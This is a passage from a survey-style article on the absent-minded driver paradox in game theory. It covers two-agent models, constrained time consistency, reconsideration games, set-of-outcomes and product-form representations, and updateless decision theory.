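Piccione and Rubinstein's remaining objection concerns the equilibria in which one agent continues and the other exits. These give an average payoff of 2, but the driver in the original story cannot average more than 4/3. If the two problems were the same, their best payoffs should be equal.

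The obvious reply is to consider only the symmetric equilibrium. The modeller assigns the labels 1 and 2, and the driver cannot find out which agent he is, so he cannot follow a rule that has agent 1 continue and agent 2 exit. Rapsch defends the restriction along these lines, as natural when one physical person is divided into two abstract agents. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves note that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, which coincides with the driver's best plan.

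The restriction does eliminate the figure of 2, but the reason for it comes from the original story, not from the game. Two separate players with equal standing may well adopt different roles, as people do when they meet in a doorway. Requiring them to behave alike because they are really one man who reasons the same way each time brings back Aumann, Hart and Perry's premise about the two intersections. Gilboa's tree then represents the first half of their position, that the driver controls only one turn, and a condition added from outside the game represents the other half.

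Symmetry also doesn't always identify the best plan. In an earlier example, leaving at the first exit was worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. The two agents then expect 1 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 + 2p₁p₂, and the game has symmetric equilibria at 0, 1/4 and 1. Both agents would prefer the equilibrium at 1, where they always drive on, but an agent who expects the other to exit should exit too. Finding the best plan therefore still requires comparing the three equilibria at the bar, before the drive begins.

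If the driver has no coin, no equilibrium satisfies the symmetry restriction. Two agents who can only exit or continue get 1 if both continue, 0 if both exit, and an average of 2 if they differ. The only equilibria are the two in which they differ, and symmetry excludes both. An agent who expects the other to continue does better to exit, for the same 2 that tempted the driver without a coin. In the game, exiting really would raise the average payoff from 1 to 2, as long as the other agent didn't also exit. Gilboa's model is therefore least helpful for the version without a coin, which Piccione and Rubinstein regard as the most paradoxical.

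### An organisation with common instructions

The two-agent game is easier to accept if there really are two agents, as in Isbell's organisation, whose members share a goal and act at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein explain that these members may lack information because they cannot easily communicate, or because headquarters has to keep its instructions simple. A strategy is then the full set of instructions, and a behavioural strategy tells each member to toss his own coin.

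Suppose an office sends every file across two desks in random order. Closing a file at the first desk is the worst outcome, closing it at the second is the best, and leaving it open at both is in between. The clerks cannot tell whether a colleague has already seen a file. If the manager must give every clerk the same rule, the best rule is to pass a file on with probability 2/3. This is Isbell's reading, and it gives the same expected payoff as in the driver problem, 4/3.

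But a manager who knows the clerks by name can tell one always to pass files on and the other always to close them, and average 2. A manager who can also fix the order of the desks can get 4. Gilboa's tree allows the first improvement because each agent has his own information set, whereas the driver's original tree rules it out. So the driver corresponds to an organisation that must give all its members the same instructions. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, liken Gilboa's model to a team and to von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of bridge as a game between two players who each consist of two people, although bridge partners know which seat they occupy.

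In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see the battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the officer in charge of the artillery, though he may still be able to send an order to open fire. A team that cannot share information may thus be able to pass on orders. A single order would solve the driver's problem, because the agent at the first intersection could continue and tell the next one to exit. An organisation therefore resembles the absent-minded driver only if its members can pass on neither information nor orders.

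Software comes close to meeting these conditions. Monderer and Tennenholtz (1999), in *Distributed Games*, consider users who send programs to auctions or other games at several places on a network. The games are supposed to run at the same time, but the machines' clocks differ, so the games run in an unknown order, and the users treat all orders as equally likely. A user may write a different program for each place or send copies of one program everywhere. Sending copies corresponds to Isbell's common instructions.

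These programs fit the model imperfectly, because they know which place they are at, though not where it comes in the order, and every game takes place whatever happened in the others. They can also broadcast messages, and Monderer and Tennenholtz show that they may do better by keeping quiet. In their example, two users' programs meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma at each of n places. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each program and mutual defection 1, while a program that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The programs cooperate until they receive an alarm, which any program sends if it sees a defection. A defector gains 2 at once but loses 2 at every place still to come. On average (n − 1)/2 places are still to come, so with three or more places a program cannot expect to gain by defecting. If a program knew that its game was the last, it would defect.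 Cooperation is possible here because the programs do not know their place in the order, the same kind of ignorance that greatly lowers the driver's payoff.

In *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, Huck and Müller (2000) argue that standard experimental methods cannot make a person absent-minded but can test Gilboa's game, with two real people as the agents. They found strong support for p = 2/3 when players kept changing partners at random.

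Monderer and Tennenholtz observe that the dispute over the right notion of equilibrium under imperfect recall concerns abstract games. They consider their notion natural because users in their setting send out programs before play begins and cannot replace them afterwards. The driver, by contrast, takes his plan with him and may be able to rewrite it at an intersection.

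## Models that say when a plan may be changed

Gilboa removed the conflict between the driver's plan at the bar and his choice on the road by modeling him as two players. Two other contributors to the 1997 symposium, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Joseph Halpern, kept a single driver and looked for rules about when he may change his plan and which of his decisions a change affects.

### What the tree leaves open

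The driver's tree does not show whether he remembers his plan on the road, when he reconsiders it, or whether a change he makes at one intersection carries over to the next. Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency assumes that the change carries over, while Aumann, Hart and Perry assume that it applies only at the intersection where he makes it.

A person who remembers his plan can even know more than the tree's information sets allow. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example of the forgotten result, the result is left or right with equal probability, and stopping pays 2. If the person goes on after a left result, choosing left pays 3 and choosing right pays −6. After a right result, left pays −2 and right pays 4. His best plan is to stop after a left result and to go on and choose right after a right one, which is worth 3 on average. Halpern and Pass (2014) point out in *Sequential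 Equilibrium in Computational Games* that a person who follows this plan and remembers it can infer at the later choice that the result was right, even though the tree puts both results in one information set there.

Forgetting the plan causes a different problem. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, alter the payoffs so that matching the result always pays 3 and failing to match it always loses 6. Two plans then tie for best, each with an expected payoff of 2.5: go on only after a left result and choose left, or go on only after a right result and choose right. If the person will not remember which plan he picked, he may do better to stop every time and take the 2. The absent-minded driver avoids this problem because his only best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which he can work out again at any intersection.

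### Battigalli's constrained time consistency

With the original payoffs, a person who sees a left result would rather go on and choose left, for 3, than stop for 2 as he had planned. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, uses a slight variant of this example and finds the temptation hard to make sense of. Under the plan, the person goes on only after a right result, and then chooses right. If he goes on after a left result, he will reach the same choice with no sign that he has departed from the plan, so he will assume the result was right, choose right and lose 6. Battigalli argues that if the person has some way of telling his later self about the change, the modeller should include it in the tree.

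In Battigalli's model, a person reviewing his plan can change only his present action, on this occasion alone, and his behaviour at any information set that the plan would never reach. Arriving at such a set would show him that he had dropped the plan, so he might expect a new instruction to take effect there.

To state the rule exactly, call two strategies *equivalent* if they lead to every outcome with the same probability. They can then differ only at information sets that neither of them reaches. A strategy b is *constrained time consistent* if, at every information set X that it reaches with positive probability,

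E(u | X; b) ≥ E(u | X, a; b′)

for every action a available at X and every strategy b′ equivalent to b. The left side is the expected payoff from keeping to b. The right side is the expected payoff from taking action a now and following b′ afterwards. Both sides use the frequency belief derived from b.

Letting a driver revise unreached parts of a plan can change whether the plan passes. Suppose again that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second 0 and driving past both 2. A driver who can count exits plans to leave at the first exit, and at the second if he reaches it. Changing only his action at the first exit would get him 0 instead of 1, so the plan passes a test that changes one action at a time. But the plan never takes him to the second exit, so Battigalli's rule lets him revise his action there too. He can then get 2 by driving past both, so the plan fails under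 this rule.

An absent-minded driver with the same plan gets no such help, because his intersections form one information set, which every plan reaches. He therefore cannot treat the second intersection as an unreached part of the plan. The rule gives him control over only the present turn. With the usual payoffs, p = 2/3 is constrained time consistent and p = 4/9 is not.

Battigalli shows that every planning-optimal strategy is constrained time consistent. He also shows that a strategy is constrained time consistent exactly when it and all strategies equivalent to it are action-optimal. With perfect recall, constrained time consistency is equivalent to ordinary time consistency, and only the best plans satisfy it. With imperfect recall, inferior plans can satisfy it too. In the example of the forgotten result, one such plan is to go on after a left result and then choose left, but stop after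 a right result. This plan is worth 2.5, while the best plan is worth 3, but no permitted change improves it.

The test also assumes a lot about what a later self can infer. Suppose the person had planned to stop after either result. The rule allows him to go on after a left result and choose left, and to go on after a right result and choose right. At the later choice he can tell that he abandoned the plan, but not which of these two replacements he chose. Battigalli discusses this kind of signalling and considers it more plausible between two selves of one person than between two people. A unique best plan may help, because the later self can guess that he switched to it. Here that guess would lead him to choose right, which is disastrous after a left result.

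Piccione and Rubinstein accept the restriction for a team with communication difficulties, but they doubt that it suits every forgetful person. Someone might be unable to memorise a detailed situation report but still remember what he had decided to do later. For example, after a left result, he could remember to choose left.

### Reconsidering only at the first visit

Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* (1997) proposes a different restriction. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, a person who reviews his strategy at an information set assumes he is there for the first time. The driver therefore sets α = 1, the only belief under which p = 2/3 still looks best to him on the road, so he keeps his plan. Halpern proves that, under this assumption, planning-optimal and time-consistent strategies coincide in a class of problems with what he calls partial recall. The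 driver's problem belongs to this class.

The assumption works only if the driver reviews his whole strategy. If he were sure he was at the first intersection and controlled only his choice there, he would continue for certain. Exiting is worth 0, while continuing is worth 2 if he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the next intersection.

Piccione and Rubinstein find the assumption hard to make sense of. They suggest one possible reason for it, which is that a driver who wants to change his plan might infer that this is his first visit, because he would have made the change at the first opportunity. But then a driver who does not want to change his plan should also draw an inference. He would have been content with it at an earlier intersection too, so he has no reason to rule out being at the second.

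If the driver draws both inferences, his reasoning is circular. Suppose he planned on 2/3 and is content with it. He could then be at either intersection, and the frequency belief gives α = 3/5, which makes him want to switch to 1/3. He infers from wanting to switch that he is at the first intersection. There 2/3 is best, so he is content again. The driver without a coin reasoned in much the same circle.

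### Runs and local states

Halpern's second proposal replaces information sets with a more detailed description of what a person knows. It draws on a framework he had developed with Ronald Fagin, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi for analysing computer systems. A *run* is one complete course of events, followed moment by moment. At each moment the person has a *local state*, which contains all the information available to him, and a *protocol* assigns an action to each local state. He knows a fact if it is true whenever he has his present local state, in any possible run. The modeller can include in the local state the person's current strategy and any changes to that strategy. Piccione and Rubinstein note that Halpern's was the only paper in the symposium to enrich the standard model in this way.

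In this framework, suppose that the driver's local state on the road consists of the sight of an intersection and the plan he made in the bar. His local state is (intersection, 2/3) at both exits, so he knows his plan but not where he is. If he departs from the plan at the first exit, his local state at the second is still the same, so the departure affects only one turn, as Aumann, Hart and Perry assume.

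Now suppose the local state includes the plan currently in use, and he always replaces 2/3 with 1/3 at the first intersection. He arrives there in the state (intersection, 2/3) and reaches the second in the state (intersection, 1/3). Because (intersection, 1/3) occurs only at the second intersection, he now knows where he is. He could adopt a protocol of continuing in the first state and exiting in the second, and get home every time. His plan would then remind him that he had passed the first intersection, as would the note on the dashboard that Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out.

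If the driver is to keep a changed plan without learning from it where he is, the modeller has to hide from him when he changed it. Local states make this requirement explicit, but they alone do not determine which version of the driver is right. Because they group together situations that he cannot tell apart, they also cannot represent a driver who would recognise the first intersection but, at the second, wonders whether it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this as another kind of imperfect recall that needs a different model.

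### Equilibrium when players forget

In the 2022 paper, Halpern and Pass return to ordinary game trees and adapt *sequential equilibrium*, a standard solution for games with perfect recall. Sequential equilibrium requires each player's strategy to be best, given suitable beliefs, at every information set, including those that play never reaches. Their players choose a strategy before the game and commit to it.

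This approach gives α = 1 a more natural meaning. Halpern and Pass ask how likely the driver is to reach each intersection during the trip, not how likely he is to be there now. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. To evaluate a strategy, they start from the information set's *upper frontier*, the points that no other point in the set precedes. The driver's upper frontier contains only the first intersection. He can evaluate his strategy from there even if he is quite unsure where he is, and 2/3 remains best.

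Halpern and Pass also let a player consider changes at several information sets together. In the example of the forgotten result, this eliminates the plan worth 2.5 that passes Battigalli's test. The person has one information set after a left result and another after a right result. By changing his behaviour at both of these and at the later choice, he can switch to the plan worth 3. For a lone decision maker, every equilibrium of this kind is planning-optimal. Halpern and Pass prove that one exists in every finite game if players can choose a behavioural strategy at random before play begins.

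They treat a change of mind on the road as part of a different game. In this *reconsideration game*, chance gives the driver an opportunity to review his strategy at each intersection with a small probability ε, but at most once per trip. He remembers that he has had a review, though not at which intersection. He can therefore use one continuation probability, p, before any review and another, r, from the review onwards. His expected payoff is

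ε(4r − 3r²) + (1 − ε)p[(1 − ε)(4 − 3p) + ε(4 − 3r)].

The first term covers trips with a review at the first intersection. The rest covers trips on which he gets past it without one. For any given p, the best r is

r = 2/3 − (1 − ε)p/2.

As ε approaches 0, the best p approaches 2/3 and the best r approaches 1/3. These values conflicted in Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis, but here they are parts of a single plan that the driver can make in the bar. If ε is 0.1, he should use p ≈ 0.72 and r ≈ 0.34, for an expected payoff of about 1.37, slightly more than 4/3. The payoff is higher because a review lets him behave differently at intersections that otherwise look alike.

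At the other extreme, ε = 1, the review always comes at the first intersection. The formula then gives r = 2/3, in agreement with Halpern's rule about first visits. So whether the driver should keep to 2/3 at a review depends on how reviews come about. A review is some evidence that he has already passed an intersection if reviews are rare and equally likely at every intersection he reaches, but not if the review always comes at the first intersection.

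Halpern and Pass can also model a driver who controls only his present turn by assuming that he forgets the review immediately, so the next intersection looks like any other. As ε approaches 0, he then has no reason to depart from 2/3 at a review.

### A program the driver may replace

Piccione and Rubinstein devised a test in which the driver can make a lasting change to his strategy. He carries a program that computes the rational strategy for problems like his. At an intersection, it displays a continuation probability p. He can type Y to carry out this strategy, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with probability p* at this and every later intersection. If p is the rational strategy, it seems he should type Y whatever p* is.

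Suppose that he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. He then compares p* with p as in the test of time consistency, and the gain from typing N instead of Y works out as

(p* − p)(4 − 6p − 3p*)/(1 + p).

This is positive whenever p* lies strictly between p and 4/3 − 2p. If the program displays 2/3, then 4/3 − 2p is 0, so the driver prefers any p* between 0 and 2/3. If it displays 1/3, he prefers any p* between 1/3 and 2/3.

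For him never to gain by typing N, the two ends of the range must coincide. This requires p = 4/3 − 2p, so p = 4/9. The gain is then −(27/13)(p* − 4/9)², which is never positive. Piccione and Rubinstein's reply mistakenly describes this strategy as continuing with probability 5/9, which is its probability of exiting.

A driver who had typed N earlier would not see the question again, which complicates the test. Suppose the program displays 2/3, the offer is 1/3, and he means to type N whenever he is asked. If he sees the question, he can therefore infer that he is at the first intersection. Typing N there is worth 1, while typing Y there and N at the next intersection is worth 2, so he should type Y. But if he means to type Y every time, N looks better. Neither intention is stable. With p = 4/9, the problem does not arise because he is content to type Y every time.

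Piccione and Rubinstein do not conclude that 4/9 is the rational strategy. They remark that it is easy to find a test that 4/9 fails, and they take this as further evidence that the model is ambiguous. For example, if the driver could override the program for one turn only, he would override 4/9 and continue for certain. He would also accept a program with p* = 2/3 in its place if someone offered it to him in the bar.

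### Specifying the driver's algorithm

The driver could assume, as Lipman describes, that any strategy he picks at an intersection will apply there and at later intersections, which again leads to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein quote Lipman as rejecting the idea of "one true way to model the perceptions of an agent with imperfect recall", and they agree with him.

They also endorse the game theorist Ken Binmore's 1996 remark that the right way or ways to proceed would remain mysterious "until we have satisfactory algorithmic models of the players we study". Such a model would have to specify what the driver stores, when he repeats his reasoning and what he overwrites when he changes his mind. The answers would then follow from these details rather than from a choice between definitions of consistency.

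The 2014 paper by Halpern and Pass takes up this approach, though not in response to Binmore. Each player chooses a Turing machine, an idealised computer, to play for him, and its running time, memory use or use of random numbers may lower his utility. The machine's internal states determine what it can tell apart, so choosing a machine also means choosing information sets. A player may rationally choose a machine that forgets. Halpern and Pass show that, under natural assumptions about how these factors affect utility, the equilibria are the same whether players commit to a machine in advance or are free to switch during play.

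A simple version of the driver's problem illustrates the choice. Suppose that a machine needs one extra state to distinguish the second intersection from the first, and that this state lowers the driver's payoff by c. A machine with the extra state always gets him home, for a payoff of 4 − c. A machine without it can toss a biased coin at each intersection, for an average payoff of 4/3. If using the coin doesn't lower his payoff, he should choose the extra state when c is less than 8/3 and choose to be absent-minded when it is more. If the extra state lowers his payoff by more than 3 and the coin lowers it by more than 1/3, his best machine drives on to the motel, for a payoff of 1.

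## Describing the problem with sets of outcomes instead of a graph

Battigalli and Halpern took the driver's tree as given and added rules about when he may change his plan. The game theorists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger instead define decision points and choices themselves as sets of outcomes, in a theory they began publishing in 2005. The absent-minded driver's information set cannot be built from such sets.

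### Decision points and choices as sets

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern pioneered the use of sets of outcomes to describe games in 1944, according to Rapsch's *Decision making in stochastic extensive form I* (2024), and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger made the approach much more general. It treats a decision point as the set of outcomes still possible there and a choice as the set of outcomes it keeps possible, so each decision narrows the set.

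Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, illustrates this with someone going out to dinner. She stands outside an osteria and a sushi-and-ramen bar, enters one of them, and then eats either pasta or fish. Each combination of restaurant and meal is an outcome, so there are four. The set of all four represents her position outside. Entering the osteria narrows the set to two outcomes, and ordering pasta there narrows it to one. A tree with one fork outside and another in each restaurant describes the same dinner.

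The sets also represent what a person knows. Suppose the diner arrives blindfolded and cannot tell which restaurant she is in. "Pasta" is then a single choice that contains two outcomes, pasta in the osteria and pasta in the bar, and "fish" contains the other two. The theory needs no separate list of information sets, because an information set is the collection of decision points at which the same choice is available. In a finite problem, a choice is available at a decision point if some outcomes still possible there lie outside the choice and one of the next steps leaves only outcomes inside it.

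### The driver's two choices overlap

D stands for the disastrous area, H for home and M for the motel. All three outcomes are possible at the first intersection, so the set {D, H, M} represents it. The set {H, M} represents the second intersection. Together with the three single outcomes, these sets form a tree that can model a driver who can count exits. He chooses between {D} and {H, M} at the first intersection, and between {H} and {M} at the second.

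The absent-minded driver needs a single "exit" choice that is available at both intersections. Exiting leads to D from the first intersection and to H from the second, so "exit" has to be the set {D, H}. Continuing leaves H and M possible at the first intersection and only M at the second, so "continue" has to be {H, M}. Both sets contain H because the driver gets home by continuing once and then exiting. But the theory requires two choices available at the same point to be either identical or disjoint, since otherwise picking one would not rule out the other.

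Another problem is that the two sets are not available as choices at the same intersections. {D, H} is a choice at both, but {H, M} is a choice only at the first, because D is already impossible at the second and keeping {H, M} there would rule nothing out. Using {M} for "continue" would remove the overlap, but {M} is available only at the second intersection, since no single step leads from the first to the motel.

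A more detailed list of outcomes does not help. The modeller could distinguish getting home at eleven from getting home at midnight, but on either trip the driver still continues at one intersection and exits at the other, so each outcome would belong to both choices.

### Why no path can visit an information set twice

The driver's case illustrates a general result. If choices are sets of outcomes that satisfy the theory's axioms, no path can pass through the same information set twice. Rapsch calls this the *Heraclitus property*, presumably after the philosopher's remark that nobody steps into the same river twice. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger discussed it earlier for problems described by a single tree, and Rapsch proves it for a wider class of problems in which chance may select one of many trees.

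Two axioms are enough to produce it. Under the first, the rule about overlaps, two choices that are both available at some point are available at exactly the same points, and are either identical or disjoint. (When chance selects among several trees, choices are compared within each tree.) Under the second, for every point still reachable from the present one, the person has a choice now that keeps all of that later point's outcomes.

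Suppose a path runs through an earlier point x and a later point y, and the same choice c is available at both. Since c is available at y, it keeps some of the outcomes in y and discards others. By the second axiom, there is a choice at x that keeps every outcome in y. That choice shares outcomes with c, so by the first axiom the two are identical. But c discards part of y, which is a contradiction.

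For the driver, x is {D, H, M}, y is {H, M} and c is "exit". The choice that keeps every outcome available at the second intersection is {H, M}. It shares H with {D, H}, so the two sets would have to be identical, but only {H, M} contains M.

Kuhn ruled out repeated visits in his 1950s definition of a game. Here the restriction follows from an account of what a choice is, which gives the theory's supporters a reason for it that Kuhn's definition lacked.

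### Rapsch's version of Gilboa's model

The theory does accommodate a driver split into two agents. Rapsch uses sets of outcomes to rebuild Gilboa's model, in which two agents face the intersections in random order. Gilboa's tree begins with a chance move, whereas in Rapsch's version a single draw selects a *scenario*. Each scenario has its own tree, so the whole problem is a forest. Rapsch's construction is meant to handle random processes in continuous time, such as Brownian motion, which are hard to model when chance is treated as another player. The driver problem serves as one of the simple examples.

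An outcome is now a scenario paired with the end of a trip. If we leave the agents' coins aside for now, there are two scenarios, one for each order of the agents, and so six outcomes. We write 1H for getting home when agent 1 comes first, 2H for getting home when agent 2 comes first, and so on.

| Choice | Outcomes if agent 1 comes first | Outcomes if agent 2 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 exits | 1D | 2H |
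| Agent 1 continues | 1H, 1M | 2M |
| Agent 2 exits | 1H | 2D |
| Agent 2 continues | 1M | 2H, 2M |

Agent 1's "exit" is {1D, 2H} and his "continue" is {1H, 1M, 2M}. The driver can get home under both choices, but in different scenarios, so the sets no longer overlap. The only outcome in neither set is 2D, where agent 2 comes first and exits, so agent 1 never gets a turn.

To represent the coin tosses, each scenario also includes two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and each agent sees only his own. An agent who wants to continue with probability 2/3 can exit when his number is below 1/3 and continue otherwise. Randomising is then an ordinary strategy that depends on a signal, so the theory does not need a separate definition of a behavioural strategy. The numbers must be independent because if both agents saw the same number and used the same cut-off, they would always act alike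 and never get home, like the driver who tosses his coin in the bar.

Rapsch proves that this model has perfect recall and imperfect information. Perfect recall here means that if two of an agent's choices share outcomes within a scenario, one contains the other within that scenario, so his later choices refine his earlier ones. An agent who acts at most once per trip meets this condition trivially. The information is imperfect because an agent doesn't know the scenario, which includes the order and the other agent's number. The model thus replaces the driver's ignorance of his own past with ignorance of a draw made before the trip.

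For a second theorem, Rapsch assumes that the two orders are equally likely and that both agents continue with the same probability p. Each agent forms his belief by conditioning the probabilities of the scenarios on his getting a turn, which again yields the frequency belief. Getting a turn does not change what he expects of his own random number, just as it would not change the bias of a coin he has yet to toss. The agents are then in equilibrium exactly when p = 2/3, and Rapsch concludes that the paradox "evaporates".

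The word "exactly" depends on the assumption that both agents use the same p. Without that assumption, Gilboa's two asymmetric equilibria return. Rapsch appeals to the symmetry of the problem and to the principle of insufficient reason, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle is a good argument for making the two orders equally likely, but a weaker one for making the agents act alike, because each agent decides how often he exits.

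### The story and the model of it

The Heraclitus property seems to imply either that absent-mindedness is incompatible with classical decision theory, a possibility Piccione and Rubinstein had raised, or that the set-based theory is less general than its supporters believe. Rapsch thinks we can avoid both conclusions by distinguishing a phenomenon from a model of it. The phenomenon is that a man on a highway cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein's tree, with both intersections in one information set, is one attempt to model this. Rapsch therefore uses "absent-mindedness" only for the phenomenon and "Heraclitus property" for the formal condition.

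On this view, one can know the driver's decision problem without knowing the graph that Piccione and Rubinstein drew for it. That seems right, since anyone who hears the story understands what the driver has to decide, and the theorists who have argued over the graph all recognise the same story. If the graph leads to a paradox and another description does not, the graph may be the cause. Rapsch takes the work of Gilboa and of Aumann, Hart and Perry as evidence that it is, since much of the paradox disappears in both.

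A critic can reply that excluding a model by axiom does not refute it. A toy car that tosses the same biased coin at every junction behaves just as the driver's tree describes. This behavior involves no contradiction, and the calculation that makes 2/3 the car's best setting is sound. The axioms exclude only the description of the car's "exit" as a set of outcomes, which the critic can take as a reason to describe choices another way.

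The axioms allow a strategy to be a Savage act, which is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Here the states are the person's information sets, and the consequences are the sets of outcomes he keeps. The exclusion of the driver's problem therefore makes precise Piccione and Rubinstein's worry that Savage's theory may not cover a decision made at the driver's information set, but it does not determine what the driver should do there.

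Repeated visits are also unlikely to be the source of the paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry kept the original graph, in which a path visits the information set twice, and their driver does not want to abandon 2/3. The conflict can also arise without repeated visits, as it did on the highway with red and green lanterns. The driver there has all four choices in the table above, where red corresponds to agent 1 and green to agent 2, and the Heraclitus property holds.

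The lantern driver's best plan nevertheless fails Rapsch's test of *dynamic rationality*, in which an agent can compare whole strategies at each of his information sets. The plan is to exit at green and continue at red, but at the green lantern he would rather do the reverse.

Rapsch also describes a general procedure for dividing a person into separate selves, one for each information set. For the lantern driver, this produces Gilboa's two agents, each controlling one turn, and the conflict disappears. The graph therefore matters less than how much of the trip a decision at one intersection controls. Gilboa agrees with Aumann, Hart and Perry that it controls only one turn, which explains why the paradox disappears in both analyses.

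If the story does not determine its formal description, Rapsch's own two-agent model needs a defence too. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection to Gilboa, that splitting the driver into two agents rules out control over a later turn by definition, also applies to it.

### Forms in which absentmindedness is optional

Other general theories of games can represent the driver's original problem. *The Category of Node-and-Choice Extensive-Form Games* (Streufert, 2020) takes decision points and choices as basic objects and does not require them to be sets. Its definition of a game allows absentmindedness but does not require it, so the driver's problem counts as a game.

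Streufert uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the transformations between them, to translate between the many styles in which theorists write games down. Two games are *isomorphic* if a reversible transformation matches up their points, choices and players and preserves each player's ranking of the outcomes. Streufert proves that if one of two isomorphic games has no absentmindedness, neither does the other, so whether a game has absentmindedness does not depend on the notation.

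Some styles can nevertheless express more than others. In one, a point is the sequence of choices leading to it. In another, it is the set of those choices, without order or repetition. Streufert shows that every game in the framework has an isomorphic version in the sequence style, but the set style can express only games without absentmindedness. The driver problem shows why. Let c stand for continuing and e for exiting.

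| Place | Sequence of choices | Set of choices |
|---|---|---|
| First intersection | | { } |
| Second intersection | (c) | {c} |
| Disastrous area | (e) | {e} |
| Home | (c, e) | {c, e} |
| Motel | (c, c) | {c} |

A set of actions cannot record that the driver continued twice, so the motel and the second intersection become the same point. Sequences of actions, which Piccione and Rubinstein used as histories, keep all five places apart. Sets of outcomes also keep them apart, but cannot represent the driver as having the same pair of choices at both intersections.

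Streufert's translations preserve only how players rank outcomes, which is enough for the pure strategies that the paper considers. Streufert notes that payoffs carry more meaning once players randomise. For example, raising the value of the motel from 1 to 3 leaves the driver's ranking unchanged, so the new problem is isomorphic to the old one, but his expected payoff becomes 4p − p² and his best p rises from 2/3 to 1. To preserve his best p, a translation may rescale the payoffs only by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Streufert leaves the category with this restriction for future work.

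### Games without a tree

Games in *product form* do not use a tree. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) adapts to games a model that Hans Witsenhausen published in control theory in 1971. Each "agent" takes one action, and a player may consist of several agents. The modeller lists the possible states of nature and the actions open to each agent. A *configuration* specifies an action for every agent and one state of nature. Each agent's information determines which configurations he can tell apart, and his strategy must choose the same action in any two configurations he cannot tell apart.

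In the product form, the order of moves comes after the set of outcomes, if there is an order at all. In an earlier version, *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) point out that a tree forces the modeller to put one of two simultaneous moves first, which is arbitrary. The product form avoids this, but it requires the game to be *playable*, a condition that a tree satisfies automatically. A game is playable if, for each state of nature and each combination of strategies, exactly one configuration agrees with what all the strategies prescribe.

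Heymann and colleagues prove that playability rules out *self-information*, where what an agent knows depends on his own action. Suppose an agent could observe whether he exits or continues before deciding. If his strategy were to do the opposite of what he observed, no configuration would be consistent with it. If his strategy were to do what he observed, both actions would be consistent with it. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) includes the absence of self-information in its definition of the model.

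A playable game may still be impossible to play in practice. Heymann and colleagues describe three people sitting around a table with their eyes closed. Each reaches out with either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap and can choose a hand based on it. Every combination of strategies has exactly one consistent result, but nobody can go first because each person's information depends on what the others have done, so no tree can describe the game. Witsenhausen gave a further condition, *causality*, that excludes such games.

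The driver poses a different problem, because an agent in product form acts only once. If we model him as a single agent, each configuration contains one action, "exit" or "continue", so he cannot get home. His best payoff is 1, the same as when he tossed the coin in the bar.

If we give him one agent for each intersection, there are four configurations. The two in which the first agent exits lead to the disastrous area, whatever the second agent does. Continuing and then exiting leads home, and continuing twice leads to the motel. Even if neither agent has any information about the other, the player can assign "continue" to the first and "exit" to the second, for a payoff of 4. This driver has forgotten what he did but effectively knows which turn he is taking, like the footballer who forgets her first choice before a penalty.

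The modeller has to add assumptions to recover the absent-minded driver. If the state of nature determines which agent comes first, as in Gilboa's model, the best payoff falls from 4 to 2. If the agents must also use the same continuation probability and randomise independently, it falls to 4/3. The information structure can represent the random order, but it cannot make the two agents follow the same rule, so the modeller has to impose that requirement separately, as in Rapsch's theorem.

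The product form makes it easy to see that, with a random order, each agent of the split driver can know whether he has a turn. This involves no self-information, because whether he has a turn depends on the order and the other agent's action, but never on his own. When a single driver controls both turns, whether he reaches the second intersection depends on his own action at the first.

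## One decision rule carried out at both intersections

The product form leaves the modeller to ensure that the driver behaves alike at both intersections. Other writers start from that requirement. They hold that a driver who deliberates at an intersection is choosing a single rule, which he carries out at every intersection he reaches. On this view, he should make the same calculation on the road as he did in the bar, maximising 4p − 3p² and keeping to p = 2/3.

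### A program that calls the driver twice

Wei Dai's 2009 post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, applies *updateless decision theory*, an approach then taking shape on the website LessWrong. An agent who follows this theory considers every possible rule for turning inputs into actions and picks the one with the best results over the whole problem.

Dai writes the trip as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure, S, at most twice. The first call gives S a random input. If S returns "exit", the payoff is 0. Otherwise, the program calls S again with another random input, and the payoff is 4 if S returns "exit" and 1 if it returns "continue". The driver knows this program and looks for the version of S with the highest average payoff. The best version returns "exit" for one third of the possible inputs, and it does not matter which third.

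The random inputs i and j serve as the coin. If they were always equal, S would give the same answer both times and the driver would get at most 1, as he would if he tossed his coin in the bar. If S had no random input, its best answer would be "continue", for a payoff of 1. So this method recommends a choice for the driver without a coin, even though he has no action-optimal plan.

Some readers of the post found the coin puzzling, because continuing two times out of three amounts to deciding to continue and letting noise reverse the decision a third of the time. One reply was that the problem forbids the best deterministic rule and leaves only bad ones. Another was that a computer's pseudo-random generator has memory, since it must store its place in a sequence of numbers to avoid producing the same number at both intersections. But a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay,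 would work just as well without storing anything.

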